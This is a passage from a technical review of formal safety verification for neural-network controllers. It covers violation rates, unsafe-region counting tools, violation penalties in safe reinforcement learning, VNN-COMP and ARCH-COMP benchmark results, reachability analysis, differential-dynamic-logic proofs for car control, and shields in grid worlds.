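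To test whether the violation rate matters in practice, Corsi and colleagues trained collision avoidance networks by reinforcement learning and picked six that earned the same maximum reward. They measured the violation rate on two rules, never turn left towards a close intruder and never turn right towards one. Then they compared each network's actions with the correct ones in a published dataset of dangerous encounters. For violation rates of about 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5%, the estimated collision rates were 14.2, 9.3, 8.2, 5.0, 3.7 and 0.7%. Networks with lower violation rates always had lower estimated collision rates, which is good evidence that the violation rate measures something the reward doesn't. But the test didn't simulate any flights, and six hand-picked networks are a small sample.

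A seventh network satisfied all 15 standard properties but still had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%. Two broad rules were almost as good a guide to collisions as the full set of properties.

In mapless navigation, the share of safe inputs was high at the start of training, probably because an untrained robot mostly stays where it is. It then rose with the success rate and finally dropped again. Corsi and colleagues attribute the drop to the robots learning shorter, riskier paths to raise their reward. By that stage, policies with equal success rates differed widely in safety, so when to stop training matters.

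### Volume is not risk

Corsi and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the real probability of failure, but their evidence comes from one policy and doesn't establish a bound. They plot the states that the policy visited in 10,000 runs of CartPole, an exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, next to the states in which it breaks a property. The two sets hardly overlap, so this policy fails less often than its violation rate suggests.

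Suppose a property covers every reading with an obstacle close ahead. A robot at the end of a corridor gets such a reading, and if all corridors in the building have similar widths, its left and right beams will each fall within a narrow band, say a tenth of their range. Those readings fill only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the property's volume but may account for a fifth of the robot's close encounters. If policy A goes wrong only at the ends of corridors, and policy B goes wrong on 10% of the volume but only on unusual readings that make up one close encounter in a thousand, then A is unsafe on less of the volume but may fail far more often.

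| Policy | Violation rate | Share of encounters affected | Wrong decisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 200 |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |

The violation rate makes B look ten times worse, while A makes 200 times as many wrong decisions. If p(x) is the density of the readings that the robot actually meets within X, the chance of an unsafe decision in one encounter is

∫ p(x) dx over X_unsafe,

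and this equals v only if p is uniform. Nothing about buildings makes it uniform. One could estimate p from recorded runs, but the result would then depend on the rooms in which the robot made them.

The violation rate also depends on the bounds of the property's box. If the toy property started at 0 metres instead of 0.1, the rate would fall from 25% to 20% even though the policy made the same decisions. Rates are therefore useful for comparing two policies on the same property, but much less useful for comparisons across properties or studies.

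### Counting and listing unsafe inputs

Finding one unsafe input is NP-hard, and counting all of them is harder still. Marzari and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that exact counting is #P-hard. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. A correct count also shows whether any unsafe input exists, because the count is zero only if there are none.

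SAT ReLU, a synthetic problem set from VNN-COMP, consists of small ReLU networks, each built from a logical formula so that its unsafe inputs are exactly the assignments that make the formula true. A fast method for counting the unsafe inputs of any such network would also count those assignments, and computer scientists know of no fast way to do that.

Marzari and colleagues report that exact methods also tend to break the unsafe region into a huge number of small pieces, which fill up memory and are hard to interpret. Newer tools are faster but give less complete answers. PREMAP approximates the unsafe region from inside and outside. CountingProVe estimates the number of unsafe inputs, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe return regions, and the guarantees of all three are probabilistic.

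Such guarantees come from random sampling. If 1,000 random points in a box are all unsafe, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the box is safe, because if more of it were safe, all 1,000 points would be unsafe less than 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tool can then list the whole box as unsafe without dividing it further.

The survey compares these tools on four tasks, including VCAS (avoiding aircraft collisions), Dubin's rejoin (joining an aircraft formation) and LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft). Each cell in its results table gives the share of the unsafe region that the tool found, the approximation error and the running time.

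| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5%, 0%, 32.4 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 0%, 85.4 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12.2 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

An exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS. RF-ProVe was about 20,000 times faster but missed almost a tenth of the unsafe region. On Dubin's rejoin, it was ten times faster than PREMAP and found more of the unsafe region. On CartPole and LunarLander, ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe, with similar coverage. The table has an exact solution only for VCAS, so the coverage figures for the other tasks presumably rest on estimates of the unsafe region's size.

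PREMAP's error of 0% means that every input on its list is unsafe, which is what a developer needs when looking for faults to fix. Inputs missing from the list can also be unsafe, and on CartPole the list omits about a quarter of the unsafe region. If a shield blocked only the listed inputs, an error of 0.3% would make the robot slightly too cautious, but the missing quarter could let it crash. For a shield, it would be better to have a list that includes some safe inputs but misses no unsafe ones, and none of the results in the table are of that kind.

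### Using violations in training

Safe reinforcement learning usually relies on a cost signal that is positive when the robot hits something and zero otherwise. The robot has to crash many times to learn from this signal, and it learns nothing from a crash about nearby states where the same action would have been just as bad. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) used the violation rate as a penalty instead.

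ProVe is too slow to run at every training step, so the training program estimates the rate by sampling. When the robot enters a state that a property covers, the program draws random readings from the property's input box, runs the network on them and calculates how often the network picks the forbidden action. It subtracts that share from the reward. If the robot has a collision that no written property covers, the program creates a new property from the action that caused the collision and a small box around the state.

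On ten networks saved at random points during training, ProVe found an average violation rate of 76.5% over three properties. Sampling 100 points gave 76.0%, and sampling 10,000 gave 76.2%. ProVe took 157 seconds on average, while sampling took about 0.06 seconds. Sampling works so well here because its accuracy depends on the number of points, not the number of lidar beams. However, it is a poor way to prove that a rate is zero. If 0.01% of a box is unsafe, 100 random points will miss the unsafe part 99% of the time.

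Marchesini and colleagues trained a simulated Turtlebot 3 with 11 lidar beams in four-by-four-metre rooms with fixed or moving obstacles. In the harder versions, the robot could drive through obstacles, which gave it an incentive to take shortcuts but produced a cost signal. They compared four methods over ten training runs each: the standard algorithm PPO without a penalty, PPO with a penalty for collisions, PPO with the violation penalty, and Lagrangian PPO, which tries to keep the total cost under a limit.

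Afterwards they ran ProVe on the trained policies. Summed over the three properties, the violation penalty led to 8% less violation than the collision penalty with fixed obstacles and 30% less with moving ones. Results varied widely between training runs, and no method reduced the average violation of any property to zero, the level needed to pass verification.

The three properties came from measurements of the robot's speed and turning distance. For a simulated drone, Marchesini and colleagues found it too hard to write properties by hand, so they used only those generated after unsafe events. The violation penalty still gave the best trade-off between reward and cost.

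Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) extended this idea in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After each collision, their CROP method takes the reading just before it, draws a small box that extends from that reading towards shorter distances, and forbids the action the robot took for inputs in that box. It then looks for an earlier property that forbids the same action. Two properties count as different if, for at least one input, one of them has a dangerously short range and the two ranges are more than 0.1 apart. Otherwise, CROP merges them into the smallest box that contains both. It empties the collection at the start of each episode to limit its size.

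The robot in this study has 23 inputs, so merging two boxes of equal size that touch only at a corner produces a box with about four million (2²²) times their combined volume. Nearly all the points that CROP then samples are combinations of readings that neither collision involved. Many of these are probably dangerous too, but the method does not check this.

Both studies tested their policies in a room not used in training. The two robots had different sensors, so the figures can be compared only within each study.

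| Training method | Task-level study: goals reached | Task-level study: collision cost | CROP study: goals reached | CROP study: collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Violation penalty, written properties | 7.7 | 17.9 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Violation penalty, CROP | not tested | not tested | 8.8 | 1.8 |
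| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

In the first study, the violation penalty gave the lowest cost and three times as many goals as Lagrangian PPO. In the second, the same kind of penalty gave a cost at least 35 times that of any other method. Marzari and colleagues don't explain this figure. The robots could drive through obstacles in this study too, so perhaps some got stuck inside one and collected cost at every step.

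Marzari and colleagues verified the trained policies on five written properties. The policies trained with the written-property penalty had the second-lowest total violation, about 10% higher than CROP's and clearly lower than that of the collision penalty and Lagrangian PPO. They write that a lower violation directly maps to a lower cost, but their results contradict this, because the policies with the written-property penalty were by far the worst in the new room.

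They also convert their training results into "11740 fewer collisions" for one comparison. They got this number by multiplying the difference in violation rate by the number of sampled points, so it counts wrong decisions on random readings, not crashes. Both teams ran policies on a physical Turtlebot 3 and published videos but no collision counts.

### The control problems in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP provides common problems for comparing the tools behind these results. It has many problem sets, most of them about images, and each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit. The table describes VNN-COMP's main control problems and three tasks that Marzari and colleagues use to compare competition tools in their survey.

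| Problem set | What the network does | Trained by reinforcement learning? | What the property states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises an aircraft when to turn | no | the advice is appropriate for a type of encounter |
| Dubin's rejoin | steers an aircraft into formation | yes | small sensor errors don't change the action |
| CartPole | balances a pole on a cart | yes | same as above |
| LunarLander | lands a spacecraft | yes | same as above |
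| cersyve | certifies that a controlled system stays safe | the certificate is learned; training of the controllers not described | the system never leaves a safe set |
| LSNC-ReLU | stabilizes a flying drone | no | the drone settles instead of drifting away |

ACAS Xu is the oldest and best known of the competition problem sets. Its 45 networks each have 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The networks compress a large table of scores that engineers computed in advance, so they did not learn by trial and error. One property requires that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The time limit is 116 seconds, although some of these problems originally took days to solve.

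The properties for Dubin's rejoin, CartPole and LunarLander concern robustness, which does not guarantee safety. A policy that always moves forward, for example, is perfectly robust to sensor noise. The properties are useful only if someone has already checked that the action is right for the undisturbed reading. Marzari and colleagues find that many tools perform about equally well on ACAS Xu but differ more in performance on these tasks, where tools based on linear bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, scale best.

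Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition gives the following numbers of problems solved on the control sets. A dash means that the report lists no result.

| Tool | ACAS Xu (186) | cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 12 | 80 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 186 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 185 | 8 | – |
| CORA | 183 | 11, one penalty | – |
| SobolBox | 161, one penalty | 6 | – |
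| NNV | 110 | 3 | – |

ACAS Xu no longer distinguishes between the leading verification tools. Of its 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 do not. Another problem set, Relusplitter, contains networks from ACAS Xu and other old sets, rewritten to compute the same function but be harder to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of that set and the next best tool solved 35%. A result on ACAS Xu therefore partly reflects how easy those particular networks are to verify.

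CORA's result on cersyve shows how harsh the scoring is. It solved 11 of 12 problems, more than any tool except α,β-CROWN, but scored −40 points because of a single penalty. This seems fair for a safety tool. SobolBox uses sampling and optimization, so it may report that a property holds when it has only failed to find a violation. It received 33 penalties on the 100 SAT ReLU problems.

The cersyve set is the most interesting one for robots. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of how the system moves and a learned function, called a certificate, that marks some states as safe. For every marked state in a bounded region, the verifier must prove that the state satisfies the safety constraints and that the next step leads to another marked state. By induction, a system that starts in a marked state then stays safe forever. The proof concerns a single pass through a network, so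 it is technically open-loop, but it gives a closed-loop guarantee because the network includes the motion model. The full benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each, far fewer than the number of readings from a typical lidar.

LSNC-ReLU uses a similar trick to prove that a drone is stable. The property concerns a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling until the drone comes to rest. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. Ordinary verifiers can then handle the problem, but the proof applies to the imitation, and a separate argument must account for how the imitation differs from the drone's actual motion. No other tool has a listed result on this set, so α,β-CROWN's score of 100 is of little use for comparing it with other tools.

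Two other sets are related to navigation but don't test it. LinearizeNN uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, but the property to verify is only that the network stays close to a simpler linear approximation. MetaRoom, which is about indoor robots with cameras, tests whether networks still recognize objects when the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

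Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest contest, which ended in July 2026 with 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points on the main track. A newcomer, Vibecheck, came second with 2,279. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The list of tools with incorrect results includes NeuralSAT, with 94, and α,β-CROWN, with one, but not Vibecheck.

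ACAS Xu, cersyve and LSNC-ReLU stayed in the competition at the same size. Ladner and colleagues also list three new control sets of 50 problems each, two based on ACAS Xu and one on adaptive cruise control for cars. All three require a new version of the competition's specification language, which can express properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. The Turtlebot loop checks needed such properties, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition has a problem set with a lidar-guided ground robot.

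## Closed-loop problem sets: proving that a whole path is safe

The cersyve problems build the motion model into the network, so an ordinary VNN-COMP tool can prove something about a whole path. Most closed-loop tools instead keep the policy and the motion model separate and use reachability analysis, which calculates everywhere the robot could be, one control period at a time. The ARCH-COMP competition's category for this method held its eighth round in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's 12 problems and the results of four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax.

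### How reachability analysis works

Suppose a set X contains every state the robot can be in at the start of a control period. With the policy f and the robot model g as before, and w for a disturbance from a known range W, the possible states at the end of the period are

R(X) = {g(s, f(s), w) : s in X, w in W}.

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) uses this definition and notes that computing the exact set is infeasible for a nonlinear system with a neural network in the loop. Tools therefore over-approximate it. They start with a box of states, bound the actions the policy can choose anywhere in the box, and propagate both through the equations of motion for one control period. The resulting set is the starting point for the next period. Tools also have to enclose every state the robot can pass through during the period, since it can clip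 a corner between two decisions.

If none of these sets touches an obstacle, the robot can't hit it. An overlap is inconclusive, as in the open-loop case.

Overestimates build up along a path because each control period starts from a set of possible positions that is already too large. Take a robot on a straight line at position p, between 2.9 and 3.1 metres from its target. In each period it moves a fifth of the way towards the target, so the policy is u = −p and the new position is p + 0.2u = 0.8p. The range of possible positions shrinks by 20% per period. A tool that uses plain intervals records that p is between 2.9 and 3.1 and that u is between −3.1 and −2.9, but not that u depends on p. For the highest new position it combines p = 3.1 with u = −2.9, which can't occur together, and gets 2.52 metres instead of 2.48. The range it computes grows by 20% per period.

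| Control periods | True width (m) | Computed width, one box (m) | Computed width, ten boxes (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 1.24 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.0023 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.0002 | 47 | 4.7 |

The last column shows the result when the tool cuts the starting range into ten equal pieces, follows each one separately and then combines the results. The error stays small for longer but still grows at the same rate. In this example, using ten times as many boxes keeps the error small for about 13 more control periods. The number of boxes needed grows with the number of uncertain quantities. With ten pieces per quantity, a robot with an uncertain position on a floor needs 100 boxes, and a drone with six uncertain quantities needs a million.

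A better remedy is to track how the action depends on the state. Many tools do this with zonotopes, sets of the form c + Gβ, where c is the centre, the columns of G are directions, and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, the position is 3 + 0.1β and the action is −3 − 0.1β, with the same β in both. The new position is then exactly 2.4 + 0.08β.

Neural networks spoil this because a ReLU unit isn't linear. If a unit's input z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, its output lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The tool keeps the slope and adds a new, independent term to cover the band between those two lines. A network with 128 hidden units can add up to 128 such terms in every control period. Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools, which passed the network's bounds to separate software for the motion, often had large errors of this sort. One-shot reachability instead treats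 several periods as one long function and bounds its output in a single calculation. This avoids the loss at each step, but the function contains a copy of the network for every period, like the twelve-turn queries for the Turtlebot.

### The navigation task

The ARCH-COMP problem closest to robot navigation is NAV. The state has four numbers: the position (x, y), the heading θ and the speed v. The policy sees all four and returns two commands between −1 and 1, a turning rate u₁ and an acceleration u₂. The equations of motion are

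ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = u₁, v̇ = u₂,

where the dot means rate of change. The policy chooses new commands every 0.2 seconds, and the robot holds them in between.

The robot starts at rest with heading zero and with x and y each between 2.9 and 3.1 metres. The obstacle is a square from 1 to 2 in both directions, and the goal is a square from −0.5 to 0.5. The straight line from the start to the goal runs through the middle of the obstacle, so the robot has to go around it. A tool must prove that every path avoids the obstacle for six seconds, or 30 control periods, and ends inside the goal.

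The first part of the proof does not depend on the policy. The acceleration is at most 1, so in t seconds the robot can cover at most t²/2 metres. After seven control periods it has moved at most 0.98 metres, and the nearest point of the starting box is 1.27 metres from the obstacle, so it cannot have reached the obstacle yet. From the eighth period on, the proof depends on what the policy does, because the acceleration bound alone would allow the robot to travel up to 18 metres by the end.

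NAV comes with two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, one on single states and the other on sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues included both to find out how the training method affects verification.

| Tool | Controller trained on single states | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved in 412 s | proved in 2.3 s |
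| CROWN-Reach | proved in 135 s, 640 boxes | proved in 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | proved in 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA needed repeated splitting for the standard controller. CROWN-Reach cut the starting box into pieces of 5 by 12.5 millimetres for that controller, while pieces of 40 by 40 millimetres were enough for the other controller. All tools ran on the same server, but each team set its own parameters and chose how to split the boxes, and the times don't include that work.

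The immrax analysis is for a slightly different robot, whose policy updates its commands continuously instead of every 0.2 seconds. This difference can change the result. On a pendulum problem in the same competition, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, but immrax found that it violates the specification under continuous feedback.

The standard controller is hard to verify, but two tools proved it safe, so a slow proof is not evidence that a controller is unsafe. All these proofs make generous assumptions: the policy receives the robot's exact position, heading and speed, the motion equations hold exactly, and the robot is a point. A proof for a robot with a body would have to enlarge the obstacle by the robot's radius on every side. The goal also sets no limit on the final speed, so the proofs don't rule out a collision just after the robot drives through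 the goal region.

### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The method behind the second controller comes from Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary training passes one state at a time through the policy. Their method surrounds each state with all states that differ from it by at most ε in any coordinate, and passes this whole set through the network as a zonotope. This gives a set of possible actions. The robot executes the centre of that set, and the training program then adjusts the policy to increase

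Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · Σ ln dᵢ,

where Q estimates the future reward, c is the centre of the action set, dᵢ is the set's width for the i-th command, and η sets the weight of the second term. Both η and ε were 0.1, so halving the width of one command's range is worth ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy learns to give similar commands in similar states, which keeps the sets small when a verifier later follows them from step to step.

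The reward for the navigation task is −|x| − |y|, minus 1 whenever the robot is inside the obstacle. Each step inside the obstacle therefore lowers the reward by as much as being a metre further from the goal. As with the Turtlebot, training only penalises collisions, and the requirement to avoid them entirely applies only during verification.

Wendl and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training, which looks for a bad disturbance near each state and trains the policy on it. Policies trained this way did better than standard ones against the same kind of attack. But when the team used reachability analysis to calculate the lowest reward that any disturbance could cause, the adversarially trained policies were no better than the standard ones. The set-trained policies could tolerate disturbances up to nine times as large before verification failed.

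Three members of the team also develop CORA, which uses zonotopes, but the results from CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach are evidence that the method does not simply produce controllers that suit CORA. A fourth tool, NNV, also verified the set-trained navigation controller but not the standard one, although it needed 1,903 seconds. However, the comparison across tools uses only one task and one pair of controllers.

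With this method, training on the navigation task took about twice as long when only the policy network used sets, and five times as long when the network that estimates Q used them too. The policies are also more cautious. On a simple drone task, the most robust one took longer to reach its goal. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, training took almost eight times as long. No existing tool can compute reachable sets for the trained Hopper policy, so Wendl and colleagues could test it only with random noise and attacks.

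*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses reachability analysis in both training and planning. It reports tests on drones and robot arms, including physical hardware, and on systems with up to 72 dimensions, far more than any in ARCH-COMP. Some of its motion models are neural networks, and in those cases a guarantee applies to the learned model, as with the imitated drone in LSNC-ReLU.

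### Spacecraft docking

The other ARCH-COMP controller that the 2026 report describes as trained by reinforcement learning steers a small spacecraft towards a larger one in two dimensions. The state consists of the position (s_x, s_y) relative to the target and the velocity. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and chooses new thrusts every second. The spacecraft must slow down as it approaches, so the property is a speed limit that depends on distance:

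speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance, with n = 0.001027.

A tool has to prove that the spacecraft obeys this limit for 40 seconds. At the start, s_x and s_y are each between 70 and 106 metres, and each component of the velocity is between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second.

Nobody has solved this problem yet. CORA stopped after 95 seconds without proving or disproving the property because its computed set grew too large, although simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach also failed on the full problem, but it proved the property in about seven seconds for velocities between −0.14 and 0.14. This halves the range of both velocity components, so the proof covers a quarter of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues list no docking result for the other two tools.

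They attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. It may also be difficult because some paths start less than 2% below that limit, so any looseness in the bounds pushes the computed set over it. At the corner nearest the target, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the fastest starting velocity is 0.28 · √2 = 0.396. With the halved velocities, the fastest start is 0.198, which leaves a margin of about half the limit. A controller trained on sets might help here, as it did in NAV, but the competition doesn't include one for docking.

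Even a full proof would show little about docking, because a spacecraft that obeys the limit for 40 seconds is still more than 80 metres from its target.

### Unicycle, quadrotor and VerticalCAS

Three more problems involve vehicles that have to reach or avoid a region.

| Problem | Controller's training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | imitation of a planning algorithm | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s, 21 boxes |
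| Quadrotor | not stated | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 boxes | not proved |

The unicycle has nearly the same equations of motion as NAV, with a tiny disturbance added to the acceleration. It starts in a box only five centimetres wide and has to reach a small target region within ten seconds, with no obstacle in the way. The unicycle's controller learned to copy model predictive control, a method that plans ahead with a motion model and replans at every step.

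The quadrotor is a drone with 12 state variables, six of which are uncertain at the start. It has to reach a 12-centimetre band of altitudes and stay there within a five-second horizon. JuliaReach could prove this only for a box of starting states with sides a hundredth of the original length, which in six dimensions is a trillionth of the original volume.

VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. It has nine networks, one for each piece of advice it may have given previously. Like the ACAS Xu networks, they encode an existing strategy. The property covers ten seconds and four initial climb rates, and it should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response. In 2026, none of the tools checked every acceleration. They assumed that the pilot always picks the middle one, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

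This assumption changes the result in one of the four cases. At an initial rate of −22.5 feet per second, the system is safe with the middle acceleration and unsafe with the worst one. At −19.5 it is safe under both, and at the two steeper descents it is unsafe under both. Always choosing the worst acceleration could miss unsafe paths that allowing every choice would catch, because a choice that looks harmless now could lead a network to give bad advice a second later.

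Most of the other problems are pendulums, carts or aircraft whose controllers learned by imitation. Only two of the 12 problems, NAV and docking, test a controller trained on rewards. This limits the evidence about reinforcement learning, because such a controller may behave oddly in situations that rarely affected its score, while one that copies a good planner inherits some of the planner's regularity.

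### What the problems leave out

In all 12 problems, the controller receives a few numbers that describe the state exactly, not readings from a lidar or a camera. The obstacle in NAV is always in the same place. The car ahead in the cruise control problem and the other aircraft in VerticalCAS do move, but in ways fixed in advance.

The controllers are also small. Sasaki and colleagues state that none has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, or 12 inputs. The Turtlebot policy, with nine inputs and 32 hidden units, would fit easily within these limits, but a closed-loop proof for it would need a model of how the seven lidar readings change as the robot moves, and that depends on the shape of every room it might enter. Researchers have done this for one known hallway and a small racing car.

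He and colleagues used POLAR, a tool from the same family as the ARCH-COMP tools, to bound the commands of their lidar policy. Bounding the commands is only one part of each reachability step, and they did not use POLAR for the rest. They note that existing work covers only low-dimensional control problems, and that verification takes more computation as the network grows because errors accumulate.

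The horizons are short, from 0.4 to 40 seconds, but frequent decisions can make even a short horizon difficult to verify. In the ten-second CartPole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and so makes 500 decisions. CORA could prove it only for a smaller starting box, with every side cut to 40% of its original length, and CROWN-Reach reached no verdict. By comparison, a robot that drives for ten minutes and decides every 0.2 seconds makes 3,000 decisions.

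The problems have also stopped changing. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 problems, which were carried over from 2024. The four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, and the main progress was that JuliaReach became faster. A stable set makes progress easy to measure, but most of the remaining gains are now in speed.

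Sasaki and colleagues call for harder problems with larger networks, richer motion and more demanding specifications. They also want a standard file format. The motion models now come as program code and the specifications as plain text, so a newcomer has to translate every problem by hand. VNN-COMP already has a standard format for isolated networks. A closed-loop version would also have to record the control period and how the controller and the vehicle exchange information, which immrax and the other tools handle differently.

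### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that a system is safe for six seconds doesn't show that it stays safe afterward. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that such time-limited proofs are often not enough in practice, since the safety of a car's cruise control shouldn't depend on the length of the trip. They instead use induction over a set of safe states, as in the cersyve problems.

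Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the idea with a car that must stay at a positive position p. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds and may choose any v with

p + T · v > 0.

If p is positive now, it will still be positive at the next decision, and the same argument then applies again. A rule like this, which permits many actions and guarantees that all of them are safe, is called a control envelope. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks such arguments for systems with continuous motion.

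Their main model has two cars on a single straight lane. The controlled car is at position x_e with speed v_e, and the car ahead is at x_o with speed v_o. The controlled car can always brake with at least b, while the car ahead may brake with up to B. Both have length L. Braking is enough to avoid a crash if the controlled car's stopping point lies far enough behind that of the other car:

x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B).

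Any other action a must leave room to brake later. If the car accelerates at a for T seconds before it brakes, it needs an extra distance of

(1 + a/b) · (v_e T + aT²/2).

The second factor is the distance covered during those T seconds, and a/b accounts for the extra distance needed to brake from the higher speed. Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, b is 5, B is 8, T is one second and L is five metres. The controlled car may accelerate at 5 metres per second squared if the cars' positions are more than 104 metres apart, and may hold its speed if they are more than 69 metres apart. Below 69 metres it has to brake, and below 39 metres even braking may not prevent a crash.

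Prebet and colleagues proved that a car that follows these rules never hits the car ahead, however long the trip lasts and whatever the other driver does within the limits. They also proved the case in which the other car is behind. The proof holds for all values of the constants, and the reaction time and braking force may vary during the drive. It assumes that neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit, that the controlled car knows both positions and speeds exactly, and that it doesn't start in a state where a crash is already unavoidable.

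To extend this guarantee from the rules to a neural network, a verifier has to show that the network picks a permitted action in every state from which braking still works. Like the Turtlebot checks, this one covers single decisions, but it guarantees that the whole path is safe because the KeYmaera X proof already covers the motion. The conditions contain squares and fractions, which standard network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that can.

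Prebet and colleagues trained two networks by reinforcement learning in a highway simulator, and both failed verification. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe decisions. Simulations from one state in each region produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Drivers in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

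The second network was trained with frequent emergency braking, and most training runs started from states in which a crash was avoidable. It then completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from these produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car, which clearly shows the difference between testing and proof. The number of regions isn't a crash rate, however, and the verifier also checked inputs with up to three more cars, using simplifying assumptions about those cars.

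The team also found that the simulator didn't match its written specification. In the default configuration, "brake" lowers a target speed by a fixed step, so a car travelling well below its target speed accelerates when the network chooses to brake. A proof about the specification would not have guaranteed the safety of a car with these controls. The two networks used a different configuration, but a few of the crashes were artefacts of the simulator's coarse time steps, since they happened even when the car braked as hard as it could.

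The approach has also produced positive results for neural networks. Teuber and colleagues checked larger VerticalCAS networks, with 270 ReLU units each, for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. They covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, whereas the ARCH-COMP version starts from a band four feet high. Leaving aside the output "clear of conflict", they found that two of the eight networks never give advice that leads to a near-collision, however long the encounter lasts, but the other six do. In one example, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

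These proofs avoid the growing sets of reachability analysis because they follow a path for only one decision at a time, but someone has to find the safe set first. For two cars in a lane, the set follows from their stopping distances, and for aircraft collision avoidance, there is an established theory to start from. A robot in an unfamiliar building could use a similar rule, always keeping enough room to stop, but the rule would only cover stationary obstacles that its sensors detect.

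## Shields tested in grid worlds

People derived the braking rule for two cars by working out by hand which states are safe. If a robot can be in only finitely many states, a program can find the safe ones by checking every state and action. Much of the research on shields therefore uses grid worlds, maps of square cells on which a simulated robot moves one cell at a time.

### Computing a shield

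*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Its program treats safety as a game between a controller, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks any outcome that a finite model allows. The program removes every state from which the environment can force a safety violation. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system in the remaining states, whatever the environment does.

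One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds at two litres per second could take the level from 94 to 100. The 93-litre limit is derived from a game with 602 states rather than written into the specification.

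This kind of shield ignores how likely an accident is, so on a slippery floor it may block almost every useful move near a hazard. A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process instead. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 for the unsafe states themselves. For all other states,

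risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over the next states s′,
V(s) = the lowest risk(s, a) over all actions a.

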